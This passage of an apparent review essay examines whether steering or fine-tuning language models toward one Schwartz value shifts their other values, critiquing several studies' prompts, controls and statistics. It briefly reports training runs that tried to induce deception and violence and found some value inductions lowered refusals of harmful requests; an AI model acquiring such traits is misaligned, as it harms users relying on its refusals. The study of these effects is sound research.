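A researcher can separate the two cases by testing the order within each half of the circle. The researcher can also use a partial Mantel test, which the University of Oslo describes in its guide to a statistics program, to check whether the circle still predicts the data after controlling for a third table. Here, that table records whether two values belong to the same camp. Partial tests can give too many false positives when the tables have strong patterns of their own, so testing within each half is safer.

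### Controls

A pattern that isn't due to chance can still come from the questions or the steering procedure, so each needs its own control.

Steering may make a model more agreeable in general. The value questionnaire has no reversed items, so a model that rates every item higher also scores higher on every value. Abootorabi and colleagues' questions have a similar weakness. Most come from a collection of arguments in which the value-expressing answer supports a proposal. A language model wrote the other answer, following instructions to object on grounds such as cost, side effects or lack of evidence. A steered model that had only become more willing to support proposals would therefore score higher on all 20 values. Centring removes only the part of this rise that is common to a row or a column. It would be better to add questions where expressing the value means opposing the proposal,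 and some that involve no value.

Neighbouring values also share words. In the phrases that Rozen and colleagues used for value anchoring, benevolence–caring is "helping and caring for the wellbeing of those who are close" and universalism–concern begins with "caring and seeking justice for everyone". A model that responded to the word "caring" would show spillover between the two even if it had no system of values. Abootorabi and colleagues had a model paraphrase every question and both of its answers, then recomputed the vectors, and the methods that had shown the circle still showed it. This is evidence against an effect of particular words or of style, including the difference between human and machine prose in the original answers. Similarity of meaning could still explain the result, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. A partial Mantel test could control for how similar the items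 are in meaning, but Schwartz put values side by side because their goals overlap, so removing all shared meaning would remove much of what the theory is about.

Abootorabi and colleagues drew 25,517 of their items from 9,324 arguments, so each argument appears under nearly three values on average. If the same argument helps to build the vector for power and appears in the test questions for achievement, steering toward power will raise the achievement score whatever the model's values are. They repeated the analysis of the vectors using arguments tagged for only one value where they could, but some values had too few of these, so only about half of the new set had a single tag. Most of the correlations with the circle became weaker, as did the one for the model's unsteered activations, but the difference between types of steering method remained. A stricter test would keep any argument used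 for steering toward one value out of the questions for the others.

As a control, the researcher steers the model with many random vectors of the same length as the value vector and builds a transfer matrix from the results. This control is needed because a strong push can damage the model. Abootorabi and colleagues found that accuracy on the target rose with the strength of steering up to a point and then declined. On two-answer questions, a damaged model guesses, and its scores drift toward 50%. In the invented example, power started at 40% and benevolence at 80%. If damage moved each score a fifth of the way to 50%, power would gain 2 points and benevolence would lose 6, which matches the directions of change that the circle predicts for steering toward power. Centring the columns removes this drift only if every vector does the same amount of damage. For fine-tuning, the equivalent control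 is to train the model on the same amount of text unrelated to values.

Individual entries in a single matrix can be very noisy. Abootorabi and colleagues sampled 200 items for each value and kept a tenth of them for testing. With 20 test questions per value, one changed answer moves a score by five percentage points. Averaging over many pairs helps, but every entry in a column uses the same questions, so any peculiarity in them affects every row. Repeating the study with new questions deals with this. Abootorabi and colleagues did so for the vectors, using 200 new items per value, and got much the same result. Repeating the same prompt helps less. Rozen and colleagues' 300 runs show how consistently one model responds to one type of prompt, but they are not 300 independent respondents. A claim about language models in general needs different models as well as more runs.

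## Prompting a model to answer as a person with one value

Value anchoring changes only the person the model answers as and keeps the questionnaire the same. Rozen and colleagues compared it with four other prompts to see which makes a model's answers resemble those of a human population. They tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2.

### Five ways to ask the same 57 questions

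The basic prompt asked only for ratings of the 57 portraits. Each of the other four prompts added a line about who was answering. The value-anchor prompt for authority over others, for example, described the person as "having the authority to get others to do what you want". The demographic prompt gave a random age, gender, occupation and hobby. For the generated persona, the model invented a character, such as Emily, a 25-year-old marketing manager who loves spending time with friends and family, and then answered as that character. The name prompt gave only a title and surname, such as Mr. Kim.

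Rozen and colleagues ran each prompt 300 times on each model at a temperature of 0, and another 300 times at 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0, a model gives nearly the same answers to the same prompt, so almost all the variation among anchored runs must come from the anchors. The list has 20 anchors, one for each of the 19 values and one for animal welfare. In an earlier version of the paper, Rozen and colleagues say that half the runs used the male wording of the questionnaire and half the female. With 20 anchors and two wordings, the 300 anchored runs at temperature 0 amount to only about 40 different respondents.

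The published list also seems to have the two power anchors swapped. It puts the phrase about authority under power–resources and a phrase about money and possessions under power–dominance. The two values are neighbours on the circle, so a swap would shift a result by only one step.

### How closely the answers matched human data

When prompted with value anchors, the models ranked the 19 values much as people do on average, with a rank correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. Many other combinations of model and prompt did about as well. GPT-4 with the basic prompt was the clear exception. It ranked conformity–rules first, though people rank it 16th, and benevolence–caring 18th, though people rank it first.

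Models can rank values in much the same order as people but differ in how high or low they rate each one. People rate power–dominance 1.40 points below their own average rating. In the anchored runs at temperature 0, the six models rated it 1.72 to 2.30 points below theirs, even though power was the anchored value in some of those runs.

The ranking also doesn't show which values rise and fall together. To examine this, Rozen and colleagues compared each model's map of the values with the human map. The table gives the range of misfit scores across models and temperatures. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and randomly shuffled labels score a little over 0.9.

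| Prompt | Lowest misfit | Highest misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Demographic | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Generated persona | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Name | 0.12 | 0.71 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4's map matched the human one about as well as a random arrangement would. The runs differed so little that their correlations reflected mostly noise. Anchoring produced a good match in every model. Rozen and colleagues also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the anchored maps and the human map, but these match the square roots of one minus the misfits, so they are probably the same result in another form.

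When Gemini answered under different names at temperature 0, it ranked values much as people do, with universalism and benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. But the map of correlations between its values had a misfit of 0.71, compared with 0.11 when the prompts anchored it to one value.

Anchoring did not always work best. At temperature 0.7, the demographic prompt did slightly better than anchoring for the larger Gemma 2 model (0.15 against 0.17), and names did almost as well as anchoring for the smaller one (0.12 against 0.11). Some models can therefore produce a circle much like the human one from prompts that don't mention values.

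Rozen and colleagues also tested the two Llama models by asking the questions one at a time, because presenting all 57 portraits at once might help a model keep its answers consistent. Anchoring still gave the lowest misfit, 0.18 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger.

### How one anchor produces a circle

To explain these maps, Rozen and colleagues looked at how each anchor affected the other values. They lined up the 19 anchored profiles so that each began at its own anchor and continued around the circle, then averaged them. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and scores fell with distance from the anchor. In five of the six models, the average followed a sine wave.

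This alignment keeps a model's general preferences from affecting the shape of the curve. Across the 19 profiles, each value appears once at each distance from the anchor, so a model's general preference for benevolence, for example, raises every point on the curve equally.

A wave of this kind is enough to produce the circle in the correlations. Suppose that each value has an angle *θ* on the circle, and that a model's score on value B when anchored to value A is

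score(B) = *b* + *r* cos(*θ*(A) − *θ*(B))

where *b* is the model's usual score on B and *r* is the strength of the anchor's effect. If the anchors are evenly spaced, each value's scores vary across them by *r*²/2 (the variance), and the scores on two values B and C have a covariance of (*r*²/2) cos(*θ*(B) − *θ*(C)). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two values:

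correlation(B, C) = cos(*θ*(B) − *θ*(C))

Neighbouring values correlate positively and opposing values negatively, and a map of the correlations forms a circle. In the anchored runs, these correlations largely reflect how anchoring one value shifts the others.

The smaller Gemma 2 model was the only one whose average did not follow a sine wave, yet its anchored map had one of the lowest misfits (0.10 at temperature 0). So although a smooth wave is enough to produce a human-like map, a model can evidently produce such a map without one.

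Rozen and colleagues print no profile for any single anchor, so their paper doesn't show whether the power anchor in particular lowered benevolence. The average curve compares values with one another, not with their levels in an unanchored model, so it also can't show whether opposing values fell.

### Steering GPT-4o on everyday questions

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports each target separately and measures changes from the unsteered model. Its items are also closer to ordinary use, because they start from 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an internet forum or an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five answers to each question. About 46 people rated each answer by how similar it was to their own thoughts, and also filled in a short form of Schwartz's questionnaire. An answer counts toward a value if its ratings have a correlation of at least 0.3 with how strongly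 the raters hold that value.

To steer GPT-4o toward power, Han and colleagues put "You value power" in its instructions, followed by a definition. The model then rated the answers on the same six-point scale as the human raters. The researchers averaged its ratings over six versions of the prompt and centred them. The table shows the changes in points on that scale, with steered values in rows and measured values in columns.

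| Steered toward | Self-dir. | Stim. | Hed. | Ach. | Power | Sec. | Trad. | Conf. | Benev. | Univ. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +0.48 | +0.10 | +0.27 | −0.12 | −0.14 | +0.39 | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.32 | +0.06 |
| Stimulation | +0.24 | +0.33 | +0.67 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.23 | +0.14 | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.82 |
| Hedonism | +0.07 | +0.24 | +0.77 | +0.17 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.29 | −0.46 | −0.89 | −0.83 |
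| Achievement | +0.63 | +0.10 | −0.28 | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.29 | −0.01 | +0.26 | −0.07 | −0.67 |
| Power | −0.28 | −0.19 | −0.18 | +0.49 | +0.55 | +0.47 | −0.35 | +0.30 | −0.86 | −1.10 |
| Security | +0.84 | −0.67 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.07 | +0.56 | +0.17 | +0.54 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| Tradition | −0.12 | −0.49 | −0.39 | −0.14 | −0.05 | +0.57 | +0.70 | +0.75 | −0.75 | +0.16 |
| Conformity | +0.36 | −0.24 | −0.33 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.45 | +0.06 | +0.38 | −0.03 | +0.19 |
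| Benevolence | +0.44 | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.26 | −0.27 | +1.08 | +0.21 | +0.41 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Universalism | +0.48 | −0.13 | +0.15 | −0.22 | −0.41 | +0.59 | +0.33 | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.66 |

Steering toward power comes close to what the circle predicts. Power's neighbours, achievement and security, rose by 0.49 and 0.47, and universalism and benevolence fell by 1.10 and 0.86. These changes are large, given that the highest and lowest values were 1.06 to 1.20 points apart in the three versions of GPT-4o that Han and colleagues measured without steering. The unintended fall in universalism was twice as large as the intended rise in power.

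The whole table fits the circle more loosely. If the ten values are spaced equally around the circle in column order, the target's neighbours rose by 0.25 on average. Values two or three steps away hardly changed, those four steps away fell by 0.23, and direct opposites fell by 0.18. 17 of the 20 entries for neighbours are positive, and 23 of the 30 for values four or five steps away are negative. The signs mostly agree with the circle, but the changes do not decline steadily with distance from the target.

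Several pairs of values clearly moved the wrong way. Steering toward security raised self-direction, its opposite, by 0.84, more than it raised security. Steering toward tradition lowered benevolence by 0.75, although the two should be compatible. Steering toward benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 but security by 1.08, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. The target value gained the most in only four of the ten cases: universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction.

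Another experiment by Han and colleagues suggests a different explanation for some of these results. They gave GPT-4o 25 demographic descriptions, such as being male, aged 60 to 79 or Hindu, and measured the changes in the same way. All 25 lowered benevolence and raised security. On average, benevolence fell by 0.45, universalism fell by 0.34 and security rose by 0.33. Giving GPT-4o almost any identity apparently makes its answers less benevolent and more concerned with security. Compared with these descriptions, steering toward benevolence did raise benevolence, by about half a point. Steering toward power still lowered universalism by about 0.76 and benevolence by about 0.41, though these drops are smaller than in the original comparison.

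Answers that count toward several values account for some of the rest. When an answer tracked two values in the same direction, those values were neighbours on the circle 62% of the time. If GPT-4o rates such an answer higher, both scores rise. Some of the gain in achievement under steering toward power may therefore come from shared answers. Shared answers can't explain the fall in universalism this way, because an answer counts only toward values that it tracks positively.

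### When the prompt is only the name of a value

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, concluded that models cannot be steered to Schwartz's values. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models of that generation a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, with the name of a value, such as "universalism", appended to the prompt. For each item, they measured how much each name changed the probability of the model's answer, then ranked the name of the value the item measures among all the names. A rank of 11 meant that this name had the largest effect, and 0 meant that every unrelated name had a larger one. The ranks did not cluster at 11, as they would in a steerable model, and the unrelated names generally had more influence.

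Differences in the prompts explain part of the disagreement. Rozen and colleagues described what a person cares about, Han and colleagues defined the value, and Moore and colleagues gave only its name. Some of Schwartz's names don't make his meaning clear. "Universalism" is also a religious doctrine, and "achievement" need not mean success in other people's eyes.

Each item's ranking also depends on a single question, while the other two studies averaged several items for each value. An oddly worded portrait can easily put the wrong name at the top of a ranking, but it has less effect on an average.

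The measure probably matters most. Moore and colleagues counted how much an answer changed, but not whether it moved toward the value or away from it. If a model follows the circle, adding "power" to the prompt should change its answer to a universalism item about as much as adding "universalism" does, but in the opposite direction. This test counts that change as influence from an unrelated value. The limits of the scale add to the problem. If a model already describes itself as very much like a caring person, its answer has little room to rise, so adding "power" can change it far more than adding "benevolence" can.

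Low ranks could therefore result from circular spillover or from the names shifting the answers haphazardly. The ranks alone can't distinguish the two, because they don't show which unrelated names had the largest effects. The safest reading is that the bare name of a value is an unreliable way to steer a model, even one that responds to a fuller description.

### Newer models

These three studies steered models from 2024 or earlier, which developers have since replaced several times. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) tested seven models, three of them from 2025: Qwen3-235B and two sizes of GPT-OSS, a family of models whose weights OpenAI published. Rozen also led the earlier study, so this is a follow-up rather than an independent replication. It includes none of the leading commercial models of 2026.

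The prompt was more detailed than an anchor. The version for power began "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then mentioned status, prestige and control over people and resources. Each model answered a 40-item questionnaire on the 10 values, 100 times for each prompt, at a temperature of 0.7.

All seven models produced a circle. Yehudai and colleagues scored its fit to human data as 100 × (1 − misfit). With equal numbers of runs for each value, Qwen3-235B scored 80.8, the larger GPT-OSS model 75.7 and the smaller one 73.6. Two older models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral, scored 84.4 and 83.6. Newer models still show the pattern, but it has not become more human-like as models have improved.

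A population in which everyone has one dominant value is also unrealistic. Yehudai and colleagues cite research in which up to 53% of people had no dominant value. When they used runs without a value prompt to represent those people, and weighted the other runs by how common each dominant value is, the average score rose from 79.4 to 82.8.

### Whether the model is only playing a part

A model could produce all these circles by predicting how power-seeking or devout people answer questionnaires, without any change in its own values. The prompt wording "Answer as a person that is" encourages this kind of prediction about somebody else. Han and colleagues also note that models' training data probably included standard questionnaires.

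Rozen and colleagues can partly answer this doubt, because their anchors don't reuse the questionnaire's wording and each mentions only one of the 19 values. They conclude that models implicitly understand how human values fit together. The evidence supports that conclusion, but a model would also need this understanding to play a part well, so the doubt remains. The Gemma 2 results support the same reading. A prompt that gives only a name or an occupation doesn't specify any values, so a model that produces a human-like circle from such prompts must be filling in the values from what it has learned about people.

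GPT-4o is less likely to have simply recalled the usual responses in Han and colleagues' test, because the items are answers to everyday questions and do not appear in any standard questionnaire. It could still have judged which answers a power-seeking person would like. Its answers as members of different demographic groups suggest that it bases such judgments partly on stereotypes. GPT-4o scored 0.51 points higher on conformity when it answered as a man than as a woman, whereas the difference in a large European survey was 0.02. Its hedonism scores for left-wing and right-wing people differed by 0.74, compared with 0.03 in the survey. The large changes under steering toward power may also partly reflect an exaggerated stereotype of power-seeking people.

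A model that seems able to recognise which option in a list fits a value can still write answers that people with that value don't identify with. While building their test, Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer questions as a person deeply guided by one value, without naming the value. They then checked whether people who held that value found the answers closer to their own thoughts. Only 9 of the 80 answers passed, and another 38 matched a different value instead. When asked about loneliness in its power-seeking role, GPT-4o advised making connections in influential circles to raise one's social standing, which Han and colleagues found forced and exaggerated.

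Yehudai and colleagues also studied what people say they do. Their five tests covered donations to different causes, a game that sets the player's own gain against a gift to charity, helpfulness, personality and everyday behaviour. For each test, they compared how values were linked to behaviour in the models and in human studies. With value prompts, the average correlation between the two patterns was about 0.59. Value prompts therefore affect much more than answers to questions about values. But the models' charity money was imaginary, and most of the other answers were self-descriptions, so knowledge of how people with a given value behave would be enough to produce this result too.

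In a variation that bears more directly on the doubt, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description of a value with a questionnaire already filled in by a value-prompted model. The average correlation fell to about 0.42. The completed questionnaire contained the whole value profile, but most models made less use of it than of two sentences describing a person. A few did use it well. This suggests that much of the effect depends on giving the model a recognisable character to play.

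Prompting cannot fully settle whether steering a model toward one value shifts its other values, because a prompt that states a value also tells the model what role to play. A stronger test would fine-tune the model and look for the same shifts without such a prompt.

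## Fine-tuning a model toward one value

A fine-tuned model doesn't need to be told to play a character, so a researcher can ask it an ordinary question and see whether its answers have changed. In three studies, researchers trained models toward or away from single values and examined the effects on other values. None of the studies publishes a transfer matrix with signs, so they provide better evidence of how much the other values shift than of whether they shift in the directions the circle predicts.

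### Why text chosen for one value carries others

The training text can be survey answers, each pairing a statement about what matters to someone with a rating; arguments for or against a proposal; or the preference pairs used in DPO. The idea of training values into a model dates back at least to *From Values to Opinions* (2023), in which Kang, Park and colleagues used "value-injected" language models to predict people's behaviour and stances. The later studies instead examine how the training affects the model.

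Text that expresses only one value is hard to write. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) describes a father making pancakes in the family kitchen. He expresses hedonism by pouring maple syrup over the pancakes and enjoying the smell, and suppresses it by going without coffee to concentrate on the children's happiness. A model that learns to prefer the second action learns to give up a pleasure, but also to look after children, which is benevolence.

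Preference pairs have the same problem. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) sorted existing preference data by the values each answer expressed, then used two larger language models to check the result. Choosing from 15 values and "none", the models assigned an average of 5.3 and 4.7 labels per answer. They may have assigned too many, since in 46% of the examples three human annotators disagreed about whether any value was present. Still, an answer chosen for honesty probably expresses several other values.

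Arora and colleagues kept only pairs in which one answer expressed the target value and the other did not. If the original data favoured the answer without the value, they swapped the preference. They did this for 53% of the empathy pairs and 64% of the violence pairs. In these pairs, people or models had originally rejected the answer that expressed the value, perhaps because it was vague or wrong, so the swap also trains the model toward whatever made that answer worse.

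Arguments also overlap, including those in Abootorabi and colleagues' collection. Schwartz's theory describes some of this overlap, but the overlap means that a shift in a neighbouring value may come directly from the training text, without any link between the two values inside the model.

### Lowering a value through survey answers

In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to answer a survey differently also changes its behaviour. They wrote 594 statements covering the 20 values used in language-model research and combined them with differently worded survey questions to make about 16,000 training examples. The model had to answer each with a single number from 1 to 6. They used three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B.

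They first recorded each model's usual rating of every statement. In each training run, they then gave statements about the target value a low rating, such as 1, and kept the usual ratings for the rest. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on its usual ratings alone, so any effect of the training format would appear there too.

This design trains the model against spillover. If training the model to value power less also raised its rating of a benevolence statement, that higher rating would count as an error, and further training would correct it. The experiment therefore measures how much spillover remains when the developer tries to prevent it.

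A revised version of the paper, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, groups the values into Schwartz's 10. The table shows results on statements the models had not seen in training. The first number in each cell is the fall in the target value, and the second is the average size of the change in the other values, both in points on the six-point scale.

| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
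|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.50 / 0.34 | 1.57 / 0.48 | 1.86 / 0.05 |
| Achievement | 3.02 / 0.32 | 3.30 / 0.54 | 2.60 / 0.11 |
| Security | 2.76 / 0.33 | 3.07 / 0.89 | 2.99 / 0.31 |
| Conformity | 2.32 / 0.38 | 1.88 / 0.40 | 3.13 / 0.41 |
| Benevolence | 2.58 / 0.34 | 3.57 / 0.75 | 3.53 / 0.27 |
| Hedonism | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.06 |
| Average of all ten | 2.26 / 0.31 | 2.39 / 0.56 | 2.56 / 0.18 |

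The training usually lowered the target value far more than it changed the others. In Qwen3, it lowered power by 1.86 points and moved the other values by only 0.05 on average. So a developer who includes the other values in the training data can keep a model's survey answers about them fairly steady.

Even the small changes in other values may have little to do with the drop in the target value. Training Falcon3 to rate hedonism lower had no effect on its hedonism ratings, yet its other ratings moved by 0.24 points, about three quarters of the usual amount. That movement probably comes from the training in general or from randomness in the model's answers. However, only 54 of the 2,916 test questions concerned hedonism, so the finding of no effect on hedonism is not very reliable. In Qwen3, how far the other ratings moved depended much more on the target value, ranging from 0.05 points for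 power to 0.41 for conformity.

These numbers can't be used to test the circle, because they leave out the direction of each change. The circle predicts that lowering power raises benevolence and lowers achievement. If each changed by 0.3 points, the average would be the same whether they moved in the predicted directions or the opposite ones.

### Whether the survey training changed behaviour

Nie and colleagues tested behaviour using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A person who cares a lot about personal security would probably excuse the refusal, and one who doesn't would be more likely to condemn it. GPT-4o labelled each post with the main value at stake and the verdicts expected from people who hold that value strongly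 or weakly. Two human annotators checked 290 labels and found most of them reasonable.

Training the models to lower a value shifted their verdicts on posts about that value in the expected direction, by an average of 18.5 percentage points in probability for Qwen3, 10.6 for Llama and 5.1 for Falcon3. Lowering self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence or universalism had a significant effect in all three models. Lowering power had a significant effect only in Llama, and lowering conformity failed in every model. Nie and colleagues also tried DPO and steering vectors with the same survey statements, but the average effects were mostly close to zero or in the wrong direction.

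Raising a value had a much weaker effect than lowering it. Fine-tuning on ratings of 6 for the target value, instead of 1, moved verdicts in the intended direction by 3.6 points in Llama, 2.1 in Qwen3 and 0.6 in Falcon3. The models already rated most values highly, which left little room to raise them, so the weaker effect isn't evidence against the circle.

The models evidently learned from the wording of the statements as well as from the value they expressed. About 75% of the conformity statements contained words of restraint such as "follow", "obey" or "respect". When GPT-4o rewrote them in more active terms, their effect on verdicts changed from negative to positive in all three models. Rewriting the universalism statements in terms of restraint had the opposite effect, changing Qwen3's shift from +14.6 points to −11.8.

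Words of restraint appeared in 56% of the statements about conservation values and in fewer than 19% of the statements about each of the other groups of values. This complicates any test of spillover, because a model trained on conformity statements could change its answers about tradition and security due to similar wording, and the result would look like circular spillover.

Nie and colleagues also had the models play text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which scores players on points, power-seeking and moral violations. Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models. It also reduced Qwen3's power-seeking score by 3.8 points and Llama's by 2.1, though Falcon3's rose slightly. Lowering power left Qwen3's power-seeking score unchanged, raised Llama's by 5.5 points and lowered Falcon3's by 1.7.

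The fall in power-seeking after achievement training matches the direction the circle predicts, since achievement and power are neighbours. But a player who cares less about winning may simply take fewer actions that bring both points and power. Nie and colleagues note that their power statements mostly describe legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, whereas the games penalise harmful ways of gaining power.

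The original version of the study changed several values at once. To reduce power-seeking in the games, it set both kinds of power to 1, achievement to 3, universalism–concern to 5 and benevolence–dependability to 4. It reports that such combinations can reduce immoral and power-seeking behaviour overall. Because it set the opposing values by hand, the result doesn't show whether lowering power alone would have raised them.

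### Everyday values in preference data

Arora and colleagues used values closer to the traits that AI companies want in a chatbot, such as empathy, curiosity and honesty. Their 15 values also included deception and violence. They used DPO to train eight open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families on preference pairs for each value, then collected answers to 6,360 requests about political issues. They used a language model to list the values in each answer.

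The table shows which other values appeared most often when the researchers induced some of the 15 values. Base models have learned only to continue text, while post-trained models have had further training to follow instructions.

| Induced value | Most frequent other values in base models | Most frequent other values in post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Empathy, innovation, inclusivity, education | Innovation, inclusivity, empathy, understanding |
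| Honesty | Respect, transparency, accuracy, persistence | Respect, transparency, fairness, accuracy |
| Justice | Fairness, equality, empathy, understanding | Fairness, accountability, equality, transparency |
| Open-mindedness | Empathy, understanding, respect, inclusivity | Empathy, inclusivity, understanding, respect |
| Deception | Accuracy, compliance, persistence, empathy | Transparency, accountability, understanding, respect, justice |
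| Violence | Compliance, empathy, understanding, accuracy, persistence | Respect, understanding, inclusivity, justice, empathy |

Some pairs make obvious sense, such as creativity with innovation, honesty with transparency and justice with fairness. Others probably reflect how these models usually write. In base models, empathy was among the five most frequent values for 12 of the 14 other induced values, including violence. These top-five lists rank values by how often they appear, not by how much they rose, so they don't show that the training increased empathy.

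Attempts to induce deception in post-trained models instead produced answers that expressed transparency and accountability. Arora and colleagues think the models' earlier safety training took precedence. The deception dataset also had only 1,780 pairs, compared with 66,509 for empathy.

A larger problem is that these lists come from models that were both trained with DPO and instructed to express the value. In the five post-trained models, DPO alone raised the average frequency of the target value from about 3% of answers to about 4%, while the instruction alone raised it to between 16% and 54%. The lists for those models therefore mostly show the effect of the prompt. Fine-tuning mattered much more in the three base models, where DPO alone raised the frequency from under 2% to between 5% and 11%, and the instruction alone had almost no effect.

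These results don't test the circle either. Arora and colleagues chose not to use Schwartz's values because they considered those values hard to express in conversation. Where their values overlap with his, the most convincing pairs tend to be too close together on the circle to test it. Social justice and equality, for example, both belong to universalism, so a rise in one after training on the other is not spillover between two of Schwartz's values.

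The training and instruction together also changed behaviour that isn't usually counted as a value. Inducing any of the values made the models express more empathy and validate the user more. Inducing empathy, honesty or legality made them refuse more harmful requests. Inducing creativity made them refuse fewer, and reduced refusals more than inducing deception or violence did. A transfer matrix that covered only values would not show these changes. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the changes in behaviour.

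### The Value Alignment Tax

Chen and Shen set out to measure what they call the "tax" that changing one value imposes on the others. GPT-4o-mini wrote 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics such as work, family and religion. For each scene, it wrote two actions for each of 56 narrow values, one expressing the value and one suppressing it, for a total of 29,568 actions. Chen and Shen grouped the 56 values into Schwartz's 10. They kept 9,002 actions for testing, from scenes that did not appear in the training data. In a sample of 54 items, human raters gave the actions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for expressing the intended value correctly.

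A model rates each action on a five-point scale, and Chen and Shen convert the rating to a score from −1 to +1. They reverse the score if the action goes against the value, then average the scores of the narrower values to get a score for each of Schwartz's 10 values. They compare these scores before and after an intervention to measure the shift in each value.

They tried to reinforce security and to suppress power, stimulation and hedonism. To do this, they prompted all four models with two, four or eight examples of decisions that favoured or went against the target value. The table gives the results with eight examples. Each cell gives the gain, which is how far the target value moved in the intended direction, followed by nVAT, their overall measure of how strongly the shifts in different values are linked.

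| Model | Security reinforced | Power suppressed | Hedonism suppressed | Stimulation suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 0.10 | 0.51 / 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.06 / 0.13 | −0.14 / 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.83 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.09 | 0.56 / 0.12 |

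Power was hard to suppress in every model, while hedonism and stimulation moved much further in three of the four. In the fourth, GPT-4o-mini, the stimulation score moved opposite to the intended direction. Additional tests that steered toward benevolence and universalism produced nVAT values in a similar range.

Chen and Shen define two measures of what happens to the other values. Gain-normalised deviation divides the average shift in another value by the size of the gain in the target:

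deviation of value *w* = average shift in *w* / |gain in the target|

If a model's power score falls by 0.20 and its benevolence score rises by 0.05, the deviation for benevolence is 0.05 / 0.20 = +0.25, meaning that benevolence rose a quarter as much as power fell. Deviation is the more useful measure for testing circular spillover because it keeps the sign and lets researchers compare strong and weak interventions. But Chen and Shen report no deviation values and base their conclusions on a measure of coupling.

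### What the coupling measure captures

Two values are coupled if their shifts tend to vary together across samples. Chen and Shen compute Spearman's correlation between the shifts for every pair of values and record the results in a matrix *R*. Coupling is different from spillover. If suppressing power raised benevolence by exactly 0.05 in every scene, there would be spillover but no variation to correlate. Benevolence could also rise in half the scenes and fall in the other half, with no average change, and still be strongly coupled to another value.

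To summarise the whole matrix, they square the correlations, add them up and take the square root, then divide by the square root of the number of values:

nVAT = √(Σ *R*(*u*, *w*)²) / √10

Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the diagonal of *R* contains ten 1s. Including them would make nVAT at least 1, but Chen and Shen's results lie between about 0.09 and 0.16, so they must have left the diagonal out. If the remaining 90 entries all have the same size *r*, nVAT is √(90*r*²) / √10 = 3*r*, and an nVAT of 0.11 implies correlations of about 0.04 in size.

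This doesn't fit their other results. They also calculate a tax for each value, the square root of the sum of its squared correlations with the other values. Under the printed formula, nVAT is the root mean square of these ten taxes, a kind of average, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. But in a plot for their GPT model, the individual taxes range from about 0.25 to 0.55, while the model's nVAT is between 0.12 and 0.15. Chen and Shen give the same formula in a preprint, so the mismatch predates the published version.

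The numbers would fit if the calculation divided by 10 instead of √10. Then nVAT would be √(90*r*²) / 10, or about 0.95*r*, and an nVAT of 0.11 would mean a typical correlation of about 0.12. This reading is more plausible, but only the code could confirm it.

A typical correlation of 0.12 could easily be due to chance. The Spearman correlation between two unrelated lists of *n* numbers typically has a magnitude of about 1/√(*n* − 1). Chen and Shen don't state *n*, but they define a value's score in each sample as an average over all its narrower values, which suggests that a sample is a scene. The test set has about 80 scenes, so chance alone would produce correlations and an nVAT of about 0.11. Across the 12 prompting conditions, nVAT averages 0.11 for both DeepSeek and Qwen, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.14 for GPT-4o-mini. Only Gemini and GPT-4o-mini would exceed the chance level, and only slightly.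 If the samples were instead the 9,002 individual actions, chance would produce correlations of only 0.01, and the coupling would be real but still weak.

The relation between coupling and gain also suggests that much of the coupling is noise. nVAT was 0.13 when a prompt suppressed Gemini's hedonism by 0.83, and 0.14 when a prompt moved GPT-4o-mini's hedonism by only 0.02. If steering caused the coupling, it should have been weaker when the steering hardly worked. Chen and Shen emphasise that interventions with similar gains can have quite different nVAT values, but noise could also produce such differences.

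They checked how stable the results were by repeatedly recalculating nVAT from 80% of the scenes, and it varied by only 0.01 to 0.02. This shows that a few scenes don't determine the result, but correlations due to chance would pass the same check. A better control would be to question the unsteered model twice, treat the differences between its two sets of answers as shifts, and compute nVAT from them.

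### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO compared

Chen and Shen fine-tuned only Qwen3-4B. For each method and target, they saved the model at several points in training and tested each saved version. The table gives averages over up to six versions. For hedonism, they had only four versions for DPO and one for supervised fine-tuning.

| Target | Gain, supervised | Gain, DPO | nVAT, supervised | nVAT, DPO |
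|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power suppressed | −0.011 | +0.093 | 0.118 | 0.135 |
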